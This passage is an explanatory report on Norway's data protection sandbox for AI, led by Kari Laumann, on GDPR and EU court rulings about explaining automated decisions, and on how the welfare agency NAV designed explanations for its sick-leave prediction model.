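# Kari Laumann and the Norwegian AI sandbox's guidance on transparency and explainability

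## Kari Laumann, the Norwegian sandbox and its report on transparency

Kari Laumann is a Norwegian social scientist who led the development of a regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence at the Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet), which supervises how organisations in Norway use personal data. Denmark's regulator has the same name. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator advises selected organisations on a real project. The Norwegian sandbox opened in 2020, and the authority used its early projects to write "How to succeed with transparency", a report on how to tell people that an AI system uses their data.

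Transparency, the subject of that report, is a principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway through the European Economic Area agreement. Under this principle, people must be able to know and understand what organisations do with data about them. AI makes this harder because a model that has learned its rules from examples may contain no reasoning that anyone can simply read. Explainability usually means making a model's workings or results understandable to a given audience. The sandbox gave the authority real systems on which to try out answers to the practical questions of how much to explain, to whom and in what form.

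### Laumann's career

Laumann came to the subject from technology policy. According to *Kari Laumann*, a biography from her time as the sandbox's project manager, she advised Norway's Parliament on the effects of new technology from 2006 to 2013 as a senior project manager at the Norwegian Board of Technology. She also spent two years in Bangkok as a vice president of the telecoms group Telenor, responsible for privacy in its Asian business units. The biography credits her with leading the work on the authority's 2018 report on AI and privacy. That report, which predates the sandbox, listed transparency and the right to information as one of four problems that AI raises for data protection.

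An OECD profile, also titled *Kari Laumann*, records that she led the building of the sandbox in 2020. She later became head of the authority's Technology and Analysis Division, and a conference programme, *Ms. Kari Laumann*, listed her in that post in June 2024. That is the latest dated evidence of her position, so it is uncertain whether she still holds it at the end of 2026. The OECD profile, which is undated, lists her instead as acting head of a department for research, analysis and politics.

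### How a project goes through the sandbox

The Norwegian government announced the sandbox in its national AI strategy of January 2020. Officials told Paul and Åm (*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, 2025) that the authority had been lobbying for one for some years, partly after a visit to its British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), which the consultancy Agenda Kaupang produced for the authority, gives the fullest account of the procedure.

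An organisation first submits a short application. If the project looks suitable, the organisation prepares a fuller application in discussion with the authority. In the rounds that the evaluators studied, a project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from taking part, and fall under the Norwegian authority's supervision. The authority also looked for questions where the law was uncertain and others could use the answers. One official told Paul and Åm that advice useful to a single company "is just normal guidance and not a sandbox project".

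An internal group drawn from several disciplines interviews every applicant. An outside reference group helps it judge each project's benefit to society. The reference group's members come from the state agency Innovation Norway, the Norwegian Computing Center, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud and Tekna, a union for technical professionals. The authority's management makes the final choice.

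At the first meeting, the authority and the successful applicant agree on which questions to take up and what activities to hold. The choice of questions matters because applicants often bring more legal problems than there is time to address in a few months. They write a project plan, and three to five workshops usually follow over three to six months. The authority assigns a project manager, who spends about half their working time on the project, and typically two more people, such as a lawyer and a technologist. Drafting of the exit report, the public report that closes a project, starts while the workshops are still running. The authority then approves the text internally and publishes it. Both participants and the authority's own staff thought the internal approval took too long.

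Participants in the first round told the evaluators that much of this method took shape as they went along. The method has continued to change. The authority earlier took the main responsibility for writing the final report, but in a 2026 project on a channel for insurance fraud tips, the participant, Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, prepared the report itself.

The advice is free, but the authority asks in return for full openness about the assessments made along the way. Representatives of the funding ministries told the evaluators that the reason is to keep participants from gaining a private advantage over competitors. Participants are not exempt from the law, but the authority wrote in its framework for the scheme that it did not intend to take corrective measures against them while they were in the sandbox, which is still some reassurance to a nervous company. Exit reports are not binding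 on the participant or the authority, and taking part earns no stamp of approval. Despite the name "sandbox", the authority does not provide a technical platform for testing.

Stenstadvold and colleagues give these figures for the first four rounds:

| Deadline | Applications | Private sector | Public sector | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| September 2021 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
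| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The authority attributed the fall in applications to less advertising and a narrower description of what it wanted. The evaluators did not see the fall as a major problem as long as the questions were sharp, but they noted that a small pool of applicants makes it harder to keep a broad mix of participants.

One ministry funded the sandbox at first, giving 3 million kroner in 2020. Six ministries together gave 9 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022. The government made the sandbox permanent from 2023 and widened it from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general.

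By December 2024 the authority had run 16 projects. Paul and Åm count nine that dealt explicitly with public services or administration and four more that touched on them. Officials told them that this tilt towards the public sector was unintended. Most applications came from the private sector (41 of the 63 in the table), but about half of the twelve admitted projects that the evaluators describe came from public bodies, so a public applicant was roughly twice as likely to be admitted as a private one. This fits Paul and Åm's explanation that the authority prefers fairly mature projects with a clear public value and partners who can set staff aside, and that in Norway those are often large public organisations.

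### What Laumann argued in public

The best record of Laumann's own case for the sandbox is a set of slides from a forum at Norway's digitalisation agency on 25 November 2020, a week before the first application round opened. In the slides, *HVORFOR EN SANDKASSE OM PERSONVERN OG KI?* ("Why a sandbox on privacy and AI?"), Laumann (2020) argued that privacy and innovation are compatible, and summarised this in a mock equation in which privacy plus innovation equals true.

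Laumann argued that the sandbox would benefit three groups. Organisations would learn what the law requires and find weaknesses while they could still change the design, and their finished solutions would serve as examples to others. The authority would learn how AI systems work in practice and could write guidance from that experience. Individuals would get new services developed within responsible limits, and so have better grounds for trusting them. She also listed planned activities, including help with data protection impact assessments (the GDPR's procedure for examining risky uses of data in advance) and an "informal inspection" to show participants what a real one might require. She ended by asking the audience which topics the sandbox should take up, how to organise it and what kind of output would be useful to them.

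All of this is a case for sandboxes. The slides have only one line on explanation, "the right to an explanation", which comes first in a list of five possible topics. They don't cover what such a right contains or how to satisfy it.

By February 2021 the authority had consulted more than 60 bodies. Its slides in a joint presentation with Arkivverket, the national archives, summarise their advice to publish the assessments and the process as well as the result. The exit reports follow that advice, which concerns the regulator's openness about its own reasoning and doesn't directly address what a hospital or a bank should tell the people whose data it uses.

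Laumann's later appearances add little on explanation. The programmes of the Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference, list her in a session on innovative technologies in April 2022, two items in April 2023 and a session on compliance sandboxes in June 2024. The summary of the 2024 session again argues for sandboxes, this time as a way to deal with increasingly complex rules, but the organisers wrote it. The evaluators' list of media coverage includes a blog post by "Kari" in March 2021, and a podcast appearance and an interview about the EU's proposal for sandboxes that April. "Kari" is presumably Laumann, but the list gives only topics and dates. A January 2022 post titled "Forklar, ferdig, gå" (a pun, roughly "Explain, set, go") sounds closest to the subject, but the list doesn't name its author.

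A similar caution applies to the sandbox panel at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in May 2022. Paul and Åm quote Norwegian officials from the transcript without naming them. One official described companies that knew the GDPR and the general guidance but still asked how it worked in practice, and acknowledged that the authority itself did not know the answer on some matters, including transparency. Such gaps are a reason a regulator might want real cases, but nothing in the quotation identifies Laumann as the speaker.

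Laumann's colleague Eirik Gulbrandsen, a senior engineer, gives explainability more space in his slides, *KI, samfunnssikkerhet og personvern*, where he connects it to the GDPR's right of access and to methods for explaining individual predictions. Laumann's documented contribution was to lead the 2018 report that put transparency among the authority's four AI problems and the building of the scheme that later produced cases to learn from.

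### From projects to a report

"How to succeed with transparency" was the first sandbox publication to cover more than one project. In the news item announcing it, which Stenstadvold and colleagues quote, the authority explained that it had spent the first two years building up cases and its own competence, and that with a tenth project about to finish, it had plenty of lessons to share. The report sets out the main legal requirements on transparency in AI, presents three sandbox projects in which the question came up, and adds a checklist for others to use. Three projects is a narrow base, and the authority had chosen all ten sandbox projects partly for how useful their questions looked to others. The report is best read as an account of practical experience, which is how the authority describes it.

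The Norwegian report was out by around the turn of the year 2022–23. The news item is from 21 December 2022, and the evaluators put publication in January 2023. On 13 January the authority held a webinar on how to communicate information about AI, with about 40 people in the room and 144 watching online. The authority's English-language list, *Reports from the sandbox projects*, gives 20 March 2023, which is probably the date of a revision or the English translation. Other dates in the list are also later than expected. For example, it gives November 2025 for the report on Finterai, a start-up working against money laundering, whose project had ended by April 2023. In its 2024 exit report on a university's trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the authority warns that it may adjust reports over time and that the text on its website is the advice that applies.

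Stenstadvold and colleagues wanted more reports of this kind. They had conducted 25 interviews or conversations, 13 of them with outside experts and similar informants. Several informants doubted that the lessons reached many people beyond what they called "the congregation", people who already follow the authority's work. Exit reports also varied in depth, and some were too descriptive for a developer to apply. A report covering several projects partly addresses these criticisms. It is hard to tell whether it reached new readers, since the authority did little to measure the effect of its communication.

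### Partner and watchdog

The evaluators viewed the sandbox largely favourably, but Paul and Åm are more troubled by it. They read the project plans and exit reports published up to February 2025, along with annual reports and seminar transcripts, and interviewed three officials between August and October 2024. Because they did so few interviews and were studying how the regulator understands its own role, their article is weak evidence on whether any particular advice was right, but better evidence on the pressures the authority was under when it gave that advice.

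In their account, the authority took on three roles in the sandbox: a partner in finding solutions, an interpreter who gives vague GDPR rules a concrete meaning, and a learner. Outside the sandbox it remained an enforcer. These roles were in tension when a project lacked a legal basis. The authority concluded that the welfare agency NAV had no sufficient basis for training a model on data about people on sick leave, and an official described responding to such barriers by pressing the ministry to change the law. Paul and Åm find it odd that a data protection regulator should treat data protection law as an obstacle to remove. The officials have a partial defence, since telling an agency that it needs a statute is a way of applying the law, and the legislature still makes the decision. But lobbying for the statute goes further, and there the criticism seems fair.

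Paul and Åm also object that selection hides a political judgement, because an internal committee decides which projects have "public value" without fully publishing its reasons. Officials said that they turned away clearly illegal projects and those of little public value, but would not give details of the excluded ones. The process was partly open, since outsiders sat on the reference group and the authority's slides of February 2021 named 21 of the first 25 applicants. But the public could not see why most of the applicants had failed. Officials answered that the point is "helping many by helping one", which explains the criterion but not how they applied it.

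Officials and critics largely agree that the authority does little to follow up on finished projects. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project", one official said. Another thought the authority was unlikely to return later for enforcement, given its resources. In 2023 it had 68 staff, received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections, and an official said it was really hard to choose between sandbox work and enforcement. Officials were surprised that nothing had apparently come of their recommendation on NAV's legal basis.

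They also responded more broadly to the worry about divided roles, saying that a sandbox is not a compliance check, that participants remain responsible for obeying the law, and that the authority keeps its power to act against them. They expected that knowing AI systems from the inside would improve inspections, though they had no examples yet. They added that nothing "horrific" had come up in the discussions, partly because most projects were still at an early stage. That is reassuring about the risk to the public, but the early stage also meant that the authority was mostly advising on explanations for services that were not yet running. It had no routine for going back to see what people later made of those explanations.

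## What the GDPR requires when AI is explained to the people affected

The GDPR covers AI under its general rules rather than in a separate chapter. An organisation that runs a model on personal data has the ordinary duties of openness, and further duties if the model makes certain decisions without a human. The regulation's articles are binding, while its introductory paragraphs, called recitals, give the reasons for the articles and help courts interpret them. Much of the uncertainty about explaining AI came from a right that appears in a recital but is not stated explicitly in any article.

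### Duties for any use of personal data

Article 5 sets out the general principle that a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must use that data lawfully, fairly and openly. *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), the Norwegian authority's January exit report on a project with the welfare agency NAV, derives from this the working rule that the controller must identify which measures people need to protect their own rights.

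Article 12 requires information to be concise, intelligible and easy to find, in clear and plain language, with particular care when it is meant for children. Recital 58 adds that pictures or diagrams may help.

Articles 13 and 14 list what the controller must tell people even if they don't ask. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person concerned, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. Article 14 applies when the data come from another source, as when a bank buys a credit score. In both cases the controller must give its contact details and its purpose for using the data, among other things. Most organisations do this in a privacy notice.

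Article 15 lets people ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. They need this access to check that the data are correct and used lawfully, and to decide whether to demand a correction or object to the use.

All of this applies to AI as it does to a customer register. None of it mentions how a model reaches its results.

### What Article 22 adds

Article 22 concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. In its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

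The article describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no one invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

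Article 22 does not apply to a system that only supports a human decision, provided that the human involvement is real. The authority stated this condition in 2022, following European guidelines.

For decisions covered by Article 22, the controller must also tell people that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and expected consequences for them. The authority suggested illustrating the consequences with outcomes from earlier cases. Articles 13, 14 and 15 use the same wording, so the controller must provide this information both in the privacy notice and in response to an access request.

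The articles require an explanation of the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22. In the authority's reading, controllers using other kinds of systems must judge case by case whether fairness and transparency require one too.

### The dispute over explaining individual decisions

"Logic involved" can mean either a global explanation, which describes how a model works in general, or a local explanation, which accounts for the result the model gave for a particular person. A lender that publishes a list of the data it considers has given a global explanation, but a refused applicant usually wants a local one.

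The GDPR's text could reasonably be read as requiring only a global explanation. Article 22 lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest the decision. Recital 71 has almost the same list but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Legislators could have put that right in the article if they had wanted it to be binding. The notice under Articles 13 and 14 also usually comes before any decision exists, so its description of the "logic involved" can only be general. Article 15 uses the same phrase, and one would expect it to mean the same thing there.

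The opposing argument is based on the purpose of the rights. Someone who doesn't know why a bank refused them can only guess at how to contest the refusal. People can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is a result to explain.

In the NAV exit report, the authority took a position between the two. It wrote that the GDPR's articles do not themselves contain a right to an individual explanation. Recital 71 does, but the authority noted that a recital is not binding and cannot create such a right alone. But it also said that, for decisions under Article 22, the explanation must enable the person to understand the reasons for the decision, although the controller does not necessarily have to disclose its source code. This is very close to requiring the individual explanation whose legal basis the authority had doubted. A controller that followed the advice would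 therefore have had to give local explanations whichever side was right about the recital.

The authority also thought that the principles of fairness and openness could require an explanation of profiling that doesn't meet Article 22's conditions, if there were good reasons for giving one. One reason it gave was the unequal relationship between a large public agency and the people who depend on it. It cited the 2018 report that Laumann led on this point, and also referred readers to that report for details of the transparency requirements. The 2022 reading applies the earlier report to a real system and appears consistent with it.

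### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency, and until 2023 it was unclear which of the two had to explain the logic to the applicant. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU court.

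The CJEU held that the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define, is broad enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay. No one disputed that the calculation was automatic. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low, and the CJEU relied on this finding to assess the score's effects. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

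It also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not have to give an explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to give one but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

The ruling's reach is less certain. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the Court took its description of how lenders use the scores from the referring court. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", so it remains arguable whether a score that lenders follow in, say, seven out of ten cases would qualify. The case also involved two organisations. When one organisation both runs the model and makes the decision, it has the information itself, so the argument about a gap in protection is much weaker. However, the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on the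 number of organisations.

The Norwegian guidance needs the most care on this point today. In 2022 the authority reasoned that a prediction alone did not have the significant effect, and that the assessment should focus on the decision a human made with its help. After SCHUFA, an organisation can't safely rely on that distinction if its staff nearly always follow the model. The authority did warn that busy caseworkers might accept every result automatically, and it called for routines to detect this. Those routines now matter more, because how often staff depart from the model may help determine whether Article 22 applies.

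### What an explanation must contain

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had not done so, because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The agency added nothing afterwards, yet the enforcing body in Vienna declared itself satisfied. The information CK had received also contradicted the assessment, since it showed her to have very good credit.

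A Vienna court then had to determine what the agency must still disclose to CK, and it appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should give her the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check this information.

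The CJEU instead held that Article 15 gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. Its main reason was that people who don't understand why a decision was made can't properly use their right to contest it. The Court cited recital 71 in support, but it based the right on Article 15, which, unlike the recital, is binding.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must give an explanation even when the system is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which specialists call a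 counterfactual explanation. The Court left the assessment to the Vienna judges, so this is one acceptable form of explanation, not a general requirement.

The words "actually applied" limit how much a controller may simplify. In 2022 the authority described a trade-off between a technically more correct explanation and a less correct one that people understand better. A controller may still leave out detail, but it can't describe something the model did not do. If the Vienna court finds that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown to CK, the company has to explain why.

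The judgment leaves unresolved one of the Vienna court's worries, that a controller could give false information. CK has a right to see her own data and check them for errors, but she has little means of testing whether a short explanation describes the model truthfully.

### An invented example: a refused loan

Suppose that a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 500,000 kroner a year, owes 1.8 million, has paid two bills late in the past two years and has been in her job for one year. The bank's privacy notice reads:

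> We may use automated systems, including artificial intelligence, to assess your application on the basis of your financial situation.

If the bank tells her only this, it has failed, because she learns that automation may have played a part but not which data the bank used or what counted against her.

The applicant complains, and the bank sends her the model itself:

> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −5 + 0.5D + 0.6L − 0.1Y. We refuse if p > 0.08.

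Here D is debt divided by annual income, L the number of late payments and Y the years in the current job. For her, z is −5 + 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.1 = −2.1, which makes p about 0.11. A statistician could work out everything from this complete and accurate answer, but it falls short of the Court's standard because most applicants could not. A modern credit model may also have thousands of such terms.

A third letter does better:

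> Our system refused your application automatically, and no one at the bank assessed it. It estimated an 11 per cent risk that you would fail to repay, and we refuse applications above 8 per cent. It used your income, your debts, your late payments over the past two years and your time in your current job. Your debts, at 3.6 times your income, and your two late payments counted most against you. You would have got the loan with only one late payment, or with debts of 1.45 million kroner or less. You can still apply again. You can also ask a member of staff to review this refusal, tell us what we have missed, or contest it.

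The formula gives a risk of about 6 per cent with one late payment and just under 8 with the lower debt. The applicant can now check whether the bank has miscounted her late payments, which is probably the most useful thing an explanation can do for her. Even with the letter, the automated refusal is lawful only if one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies. If the bank had bought the 11 per cent figure from an agency and refused everyone above 8, the agency would also have to give her an explanation under the SCHUFA judgment.

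### Trade secrets

A lender may object that its limits and weights are commercially valuable. Recital 63 recognises trade secrets as a ground for restricting access, but the lender should still provide some information. Austrian law went further and generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret.

The CJEU found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. A controller that thinks the required information contains a trade secret, or another person's data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the applicant may see. The controller can't settle the question by asserting secrecy, as SCHUFA had tried to do. In many cases the conflict may not arise, since the kind of short explanation the Court wants reveals much less than a formula.

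### The Norwegian reading after the judgments

Norway is outside the EU, and its courts can't refer questions to the Court. But these judgments carry great weight in Norway, because the European Economic Area agreement is meant to ensure that shared rules are interpreted the same way.

The judgment supports the main practical advice in *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV*, where the authority advised controllers to prefer a meaningful explanation to one built on advanced mathematics and saw no general need to publish source code. The Court agrees but is stricter in one respect, because disclosing the whole algorithm does not fulfil the duty to explain. The authority's doubt about whether people have a right to an individual explanation is out of date for decisions under Article 22. The judgment also addresses trade secrets, which the exit report, concerning a public agency's own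 model, did not discuss.

Both judgments concern decisions covered by Article 22, so neither settles whether fairness can also require an explanation outside that article, as the authority believes. The authority's view is a reasonable reading of Article 5, and it matters in practice because many public bodies use AI to support human decisions. For now, a controller could disagree with it without contradicting the Court.

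### The AI Act and proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill part of this gap. As adopted in 2024, it lets a person ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide one.

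The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is less clear. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade federation Leaseurope says they moved the start of the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Those requirements are in a different chapter from Article 86, so the new dates don't by themselves determine when the right begins.

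The AI Act does not yet apply in Norway. The government sent out a draft AI law in June 2025 and received close to 150 responses, according to the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, but missed its target of late summer 2026. The minister responsible now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, as reported in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), but that depends on negotiations with the EU. Teige's *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) notes that a consultation on the EU's amendments opened on 30 October. Until a law is in place, people in Norway have to rely mainly on the GDPR for an explanation, although Norwegian companies must follow the AI Act when their systems are for use in the EU.

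The GDPR may change as well. The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The member states did not agree their position until 21 October 2026, so the assessment is weak evidence of what they decided. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which it will negotiate with the member states. The Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15, which relies on Article 22 to define the decisions it covers. Amending Article 22 would not in itself abolish that right, but a narrower definition there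 would narrow it.

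## How the welfare agency NAV designed explanations of its sick-leave predictions

NAV, Norway's welfare agency, pays benefits to people on sick leave and helps them return to work. In spring 2021 it entered the sandbox with a machine-learning model that predicts how long a sick leave will last. The authority's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV*, describes the tool as almost ready for use. But according to Høgåsen's *Prediksjoner av sykefraværslengde i NAV* (2021), the development team had spent most of its time that spring on the data, had not yet compared algorithms systematically and had only just started on explainability. NAV could therefore still change both the model and the explanations.

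### The decision at week 17

Norwegian law requires NAV, the employer and the employee on sick leave to meet by week 26, unless the meeting is "obviously unnecessary". NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to call one. An adviser asks the employee and the employer, and NAV must hold the meeting if either wants it. If neither does, the adviser may skip it, but the exception is narrow. An adviser who expects the employee to recover soon must review the medical information and judge whether the doctor's recovery date is realistic. NAV suspected that it was holding too many of these meetings, and it wanted the model to help predict when employees would recover.

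The main source of data is the sick notes that doctors send in. Høgåsen reports that NAV listed 13 broad categories of information, from which the team could derive up to 300 columns of data. The data include diagnosis, age, recovery plan and sick-leave percentage (how much of a full job the person is off). The team trained the model only on absences that had lasted at least 17 weeks, which were about 9 per cent of those reported in 2018. It used only information that an adviser would have had by week 17.

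NAV used gradient boosting, an algorithm that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It predicts well from tables of data, but people can't easily see how it reached a prediction. The model estimates how many days of leave remain, and the system simplifies this for the adviser. If the model predicts another 130 days in week 17, when week 26 is 63 days away, the system tells the adviser that the person will probably still be on sick leave then. The adviser then decides whether to hold the meeting.

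The legal test is whether a meeting is unnecessary, but the model estimates how long someone will be away. A meeting can be unnecessary even when the absence is long, as the exit report says may be true for some pregnant employees. In such a case, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the prediction gives the adviser no reason to call a meeting.

### Whether the prediction is a decision

NAV worried about Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, because the agency's own statute allows full automation only where a decision involves no discretion. According to Høgåsen, NAV therefore expected that a system covered by Article 22 would be unlawful without new legislation. The agency thought the article could be read very narrowly or very broadly, and was unsure which reading was right.

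The authority had little doubt that the decision would not be automated under the tool as planned, because an adviser would weigh the prediction along with other information. But NAV hoped to automate the whole step eventually, so the authority considered that case too. A summons creates a duty to attend, and someone who stays away can in the extreme case lose their sick pay, so an automated summons might reach the Article 22 threshold. A decision not to summon creates no duty, and the person can still demand a meeting, so the authority thought it might fall below the threshold as long as the right to a meeting was real. The authority left NAV to judge whether it could separate the two outcomes in practice.

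NAV could perhaps have done so by letting software drop meetings and sending every other case to an adviser. But then no adviser would have reviewed the decisions to drop a meeting, and NAV considered a missing meeting a more serious error than a needless one. The authority noted that not everyone on sick leave has the resources to ask for a meeting. Although a summons is the heavier outcome under Article 22, going without a meeting may do more harm to someone who needs help getting back to work.

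The SCHUFA ruling has since weakened the authority's argument that the prediction alone was not the decision. If advisers called a meeting nearly every time the model predicted a long leave, someone could argue that the prediction was effectively the decision.

The ruling probably doesn't make NAV's planned tool an automated decision, though that would depend on how advisers used it. Under Norwegian rules, NAV must hold the meeting whenever the employee or the employer asks for it, whatever the model predicts. The law also requires a summons by default, so a prediction of a long leave often changes nothing for the person. The model has the most influence when its prediction leads an adviser to drop a meeting, and the authority thought that outcome was less likely to fall under Article 22.

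### What each person would see

NAV planned both global and local explanations. The two main audiences were advisers and people on sick leave, and NAV's plans for them differed:

| Audience | How the model works | Why it gave this result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | A general description, an overview of the data, and instructions for using the prediction in casework | Three factors pointing to a longer leave and three pointing to a shorter one |
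| Person on sick leave | Notice of the right to object before NAV makes a prediction, how NAV built the model, and which variables it uses | The main factors in each direction, which NAV was still only considering |

Beside the prediction, the adviser's screen would also show whether the employee and the employer thought a meeting was needed. This is sensible, since the adviser might otherwise overlook their views. The authority also suggested adding results for comparable groups to the individual explanation, so that advisers could notice discrimination.

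The weak point, at the bottom right of the table, is that NAV had not decided whether to tell the person concerned why the model gave a result, though it had a firm plan to tell advisers. That person is often best placed to spot a mistake in the data, and there was plenty of room for mistakes. Høgåsen describes doctors overwriting the dates on sick notes and sending contradictory notes, so the team had to work out for itself when an absence had ended. The data scientist at NAV thought it important that people could recognise themselves in the information about them. Someone who sees "earlier absences" among the factors can at least ask which absences NAV means.

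NAV wanted to tell people before it made a prediction that they could object to the profiling itself, because someone who learns about the prediction only afterwards can contest it but can no longer prevent it.

### Accuracy against simplicity

NAV faced a practical trade-off between a correct explanation and an understandable one. According to the exit report, the agency could not show a busy adviser how 100 variables had contributed to a prediction, so it had to group them and select a few.

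Løland and Prabhu's presentation *eXplego* (2023) covers how to choose methods for explaining AI. In it, Prabhu, a data scientist at NAV, lists three problems with explaining the sick-leave model's variables one by one: they depended on each other, some were very technical, and there were too many. The team turned to grouped Shapley values, which give related variables one joint value. A Shapley value measures how much an input moves a prediction, by comparing results with and without that input across combinations of the others and averaging the differences.

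Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 80 more days for an average case and 130 for this one. The Shapley values divide the 50 extra days among the groups. The diagnosis adds 30 days, an unstable sick-leave percentage adds 22 and earlier absences add 12, while the recovery plan subtracts 9, age subtracts 6 and occupation subtracts 5. The six factors shown to the adviser account for 44 of the 50 days. The other 6 come from groups that the screen leaves out.

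That loss is small, but grouping can hide more. Suppose one of the missing groups concerns the doctor's past practice, and one variable in it adds 14 days while another takes off 12. The group adds only 2 days in total, so it isn't shown on the screen, although one of its variables moved the prediction more than the earlier absences did. Advisers can do without this detail, but anyone checking the model for errors needs it. This is a good reason to keep the full version for the other audiences NAV identified, including the people responsible for the model and the supervisory authorities.

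An explanation can sometimes be put in plain words with little loss of accuracy. For example, the data scientist told Høgåsen that a steadily falling sick-leave percentage usually pointed to a shorter leave, while one that went up and down pointed to a longer one, even if the latest figure was low.

An understandable explanation may still fail to convince. In one slide from Løland and Prabhu, a caseworker responds to the grouped values by asking why those factors mattered, since they weren't the ones the caseworker would have emphasised. Shapley values show which factors influenced the prediction, but they don't give a medical or practical reason why those factors should matter. The model may have found a real pattern that advisers miss, or it may have learned from a quirk in the records.

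The same presentation includes a lawyer's doubt that local explanations of complex models satisfy the Norwegian Public Administration Act's requirement to give reasons. The lawyer concluded that agencies should choose simpler models for automated decisions. This objection may not apply directly to NAV's tool, since the authority did not regard the decision about a meeting as a formal individual decision under that act. Even so, a simpler model could avoid the trade-off. The authority compared different explanations of a complex model, whereas a simple enough model could have an explanation that is both short and exact, though its predictions might be worse. NAV could still have switched algorithms easily in 2021, and was prepared to if gradient boosting proved too hard to explain. The exit report doesn't estimate how much less accurate a simpler model would have been, which NAV would need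 to know to decide whether to switch.

### Following the model too much or too little

The authority wanted the explanations to prevent two opposite failures. One was that advisers would accept every prediction. They handle many cases a day, and if the model usually seems right, they may be tempted to trust it over their own judgment, especially if they are new to the job. The exit report calls this "snikautomatisering", or creeping automation, in which a human still formally makes the decision but the model determines it in practice. The other failure was that advisers would find the predictions strange and ignore them, so NAV would get no benefit from the tool.

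The proposed remedies were training, clear instructions, a meaningful explanation in each case and routines for detecting when decisions had become automatic. The authority argued, plausibly, that good explanations increase advisers' trust and help them judge a prediction independently, but these two effects can conflict. More trust makes advisers less likely to ignore predictions, and it may also make them more likely to follow predictions automatically. A list of three factors in each direction looks equally reasonable whether the prediction is right or wrong, and an adviser in a hurry may take the reasons as a sign that the model is reliable. The authority noticed a related risk, that explanations might start to seem standardised and so offer little guidance over time.

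There is little direct evidence on whether explanations make caseworkers less likely to follow bad predictions. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an article on public employment services, notes that few earlier works had analysed explainability in these services. It names two exceptions. One, by Zejnilovic and colleagues (2021), studied how explanations affected caseworkers' decisions.

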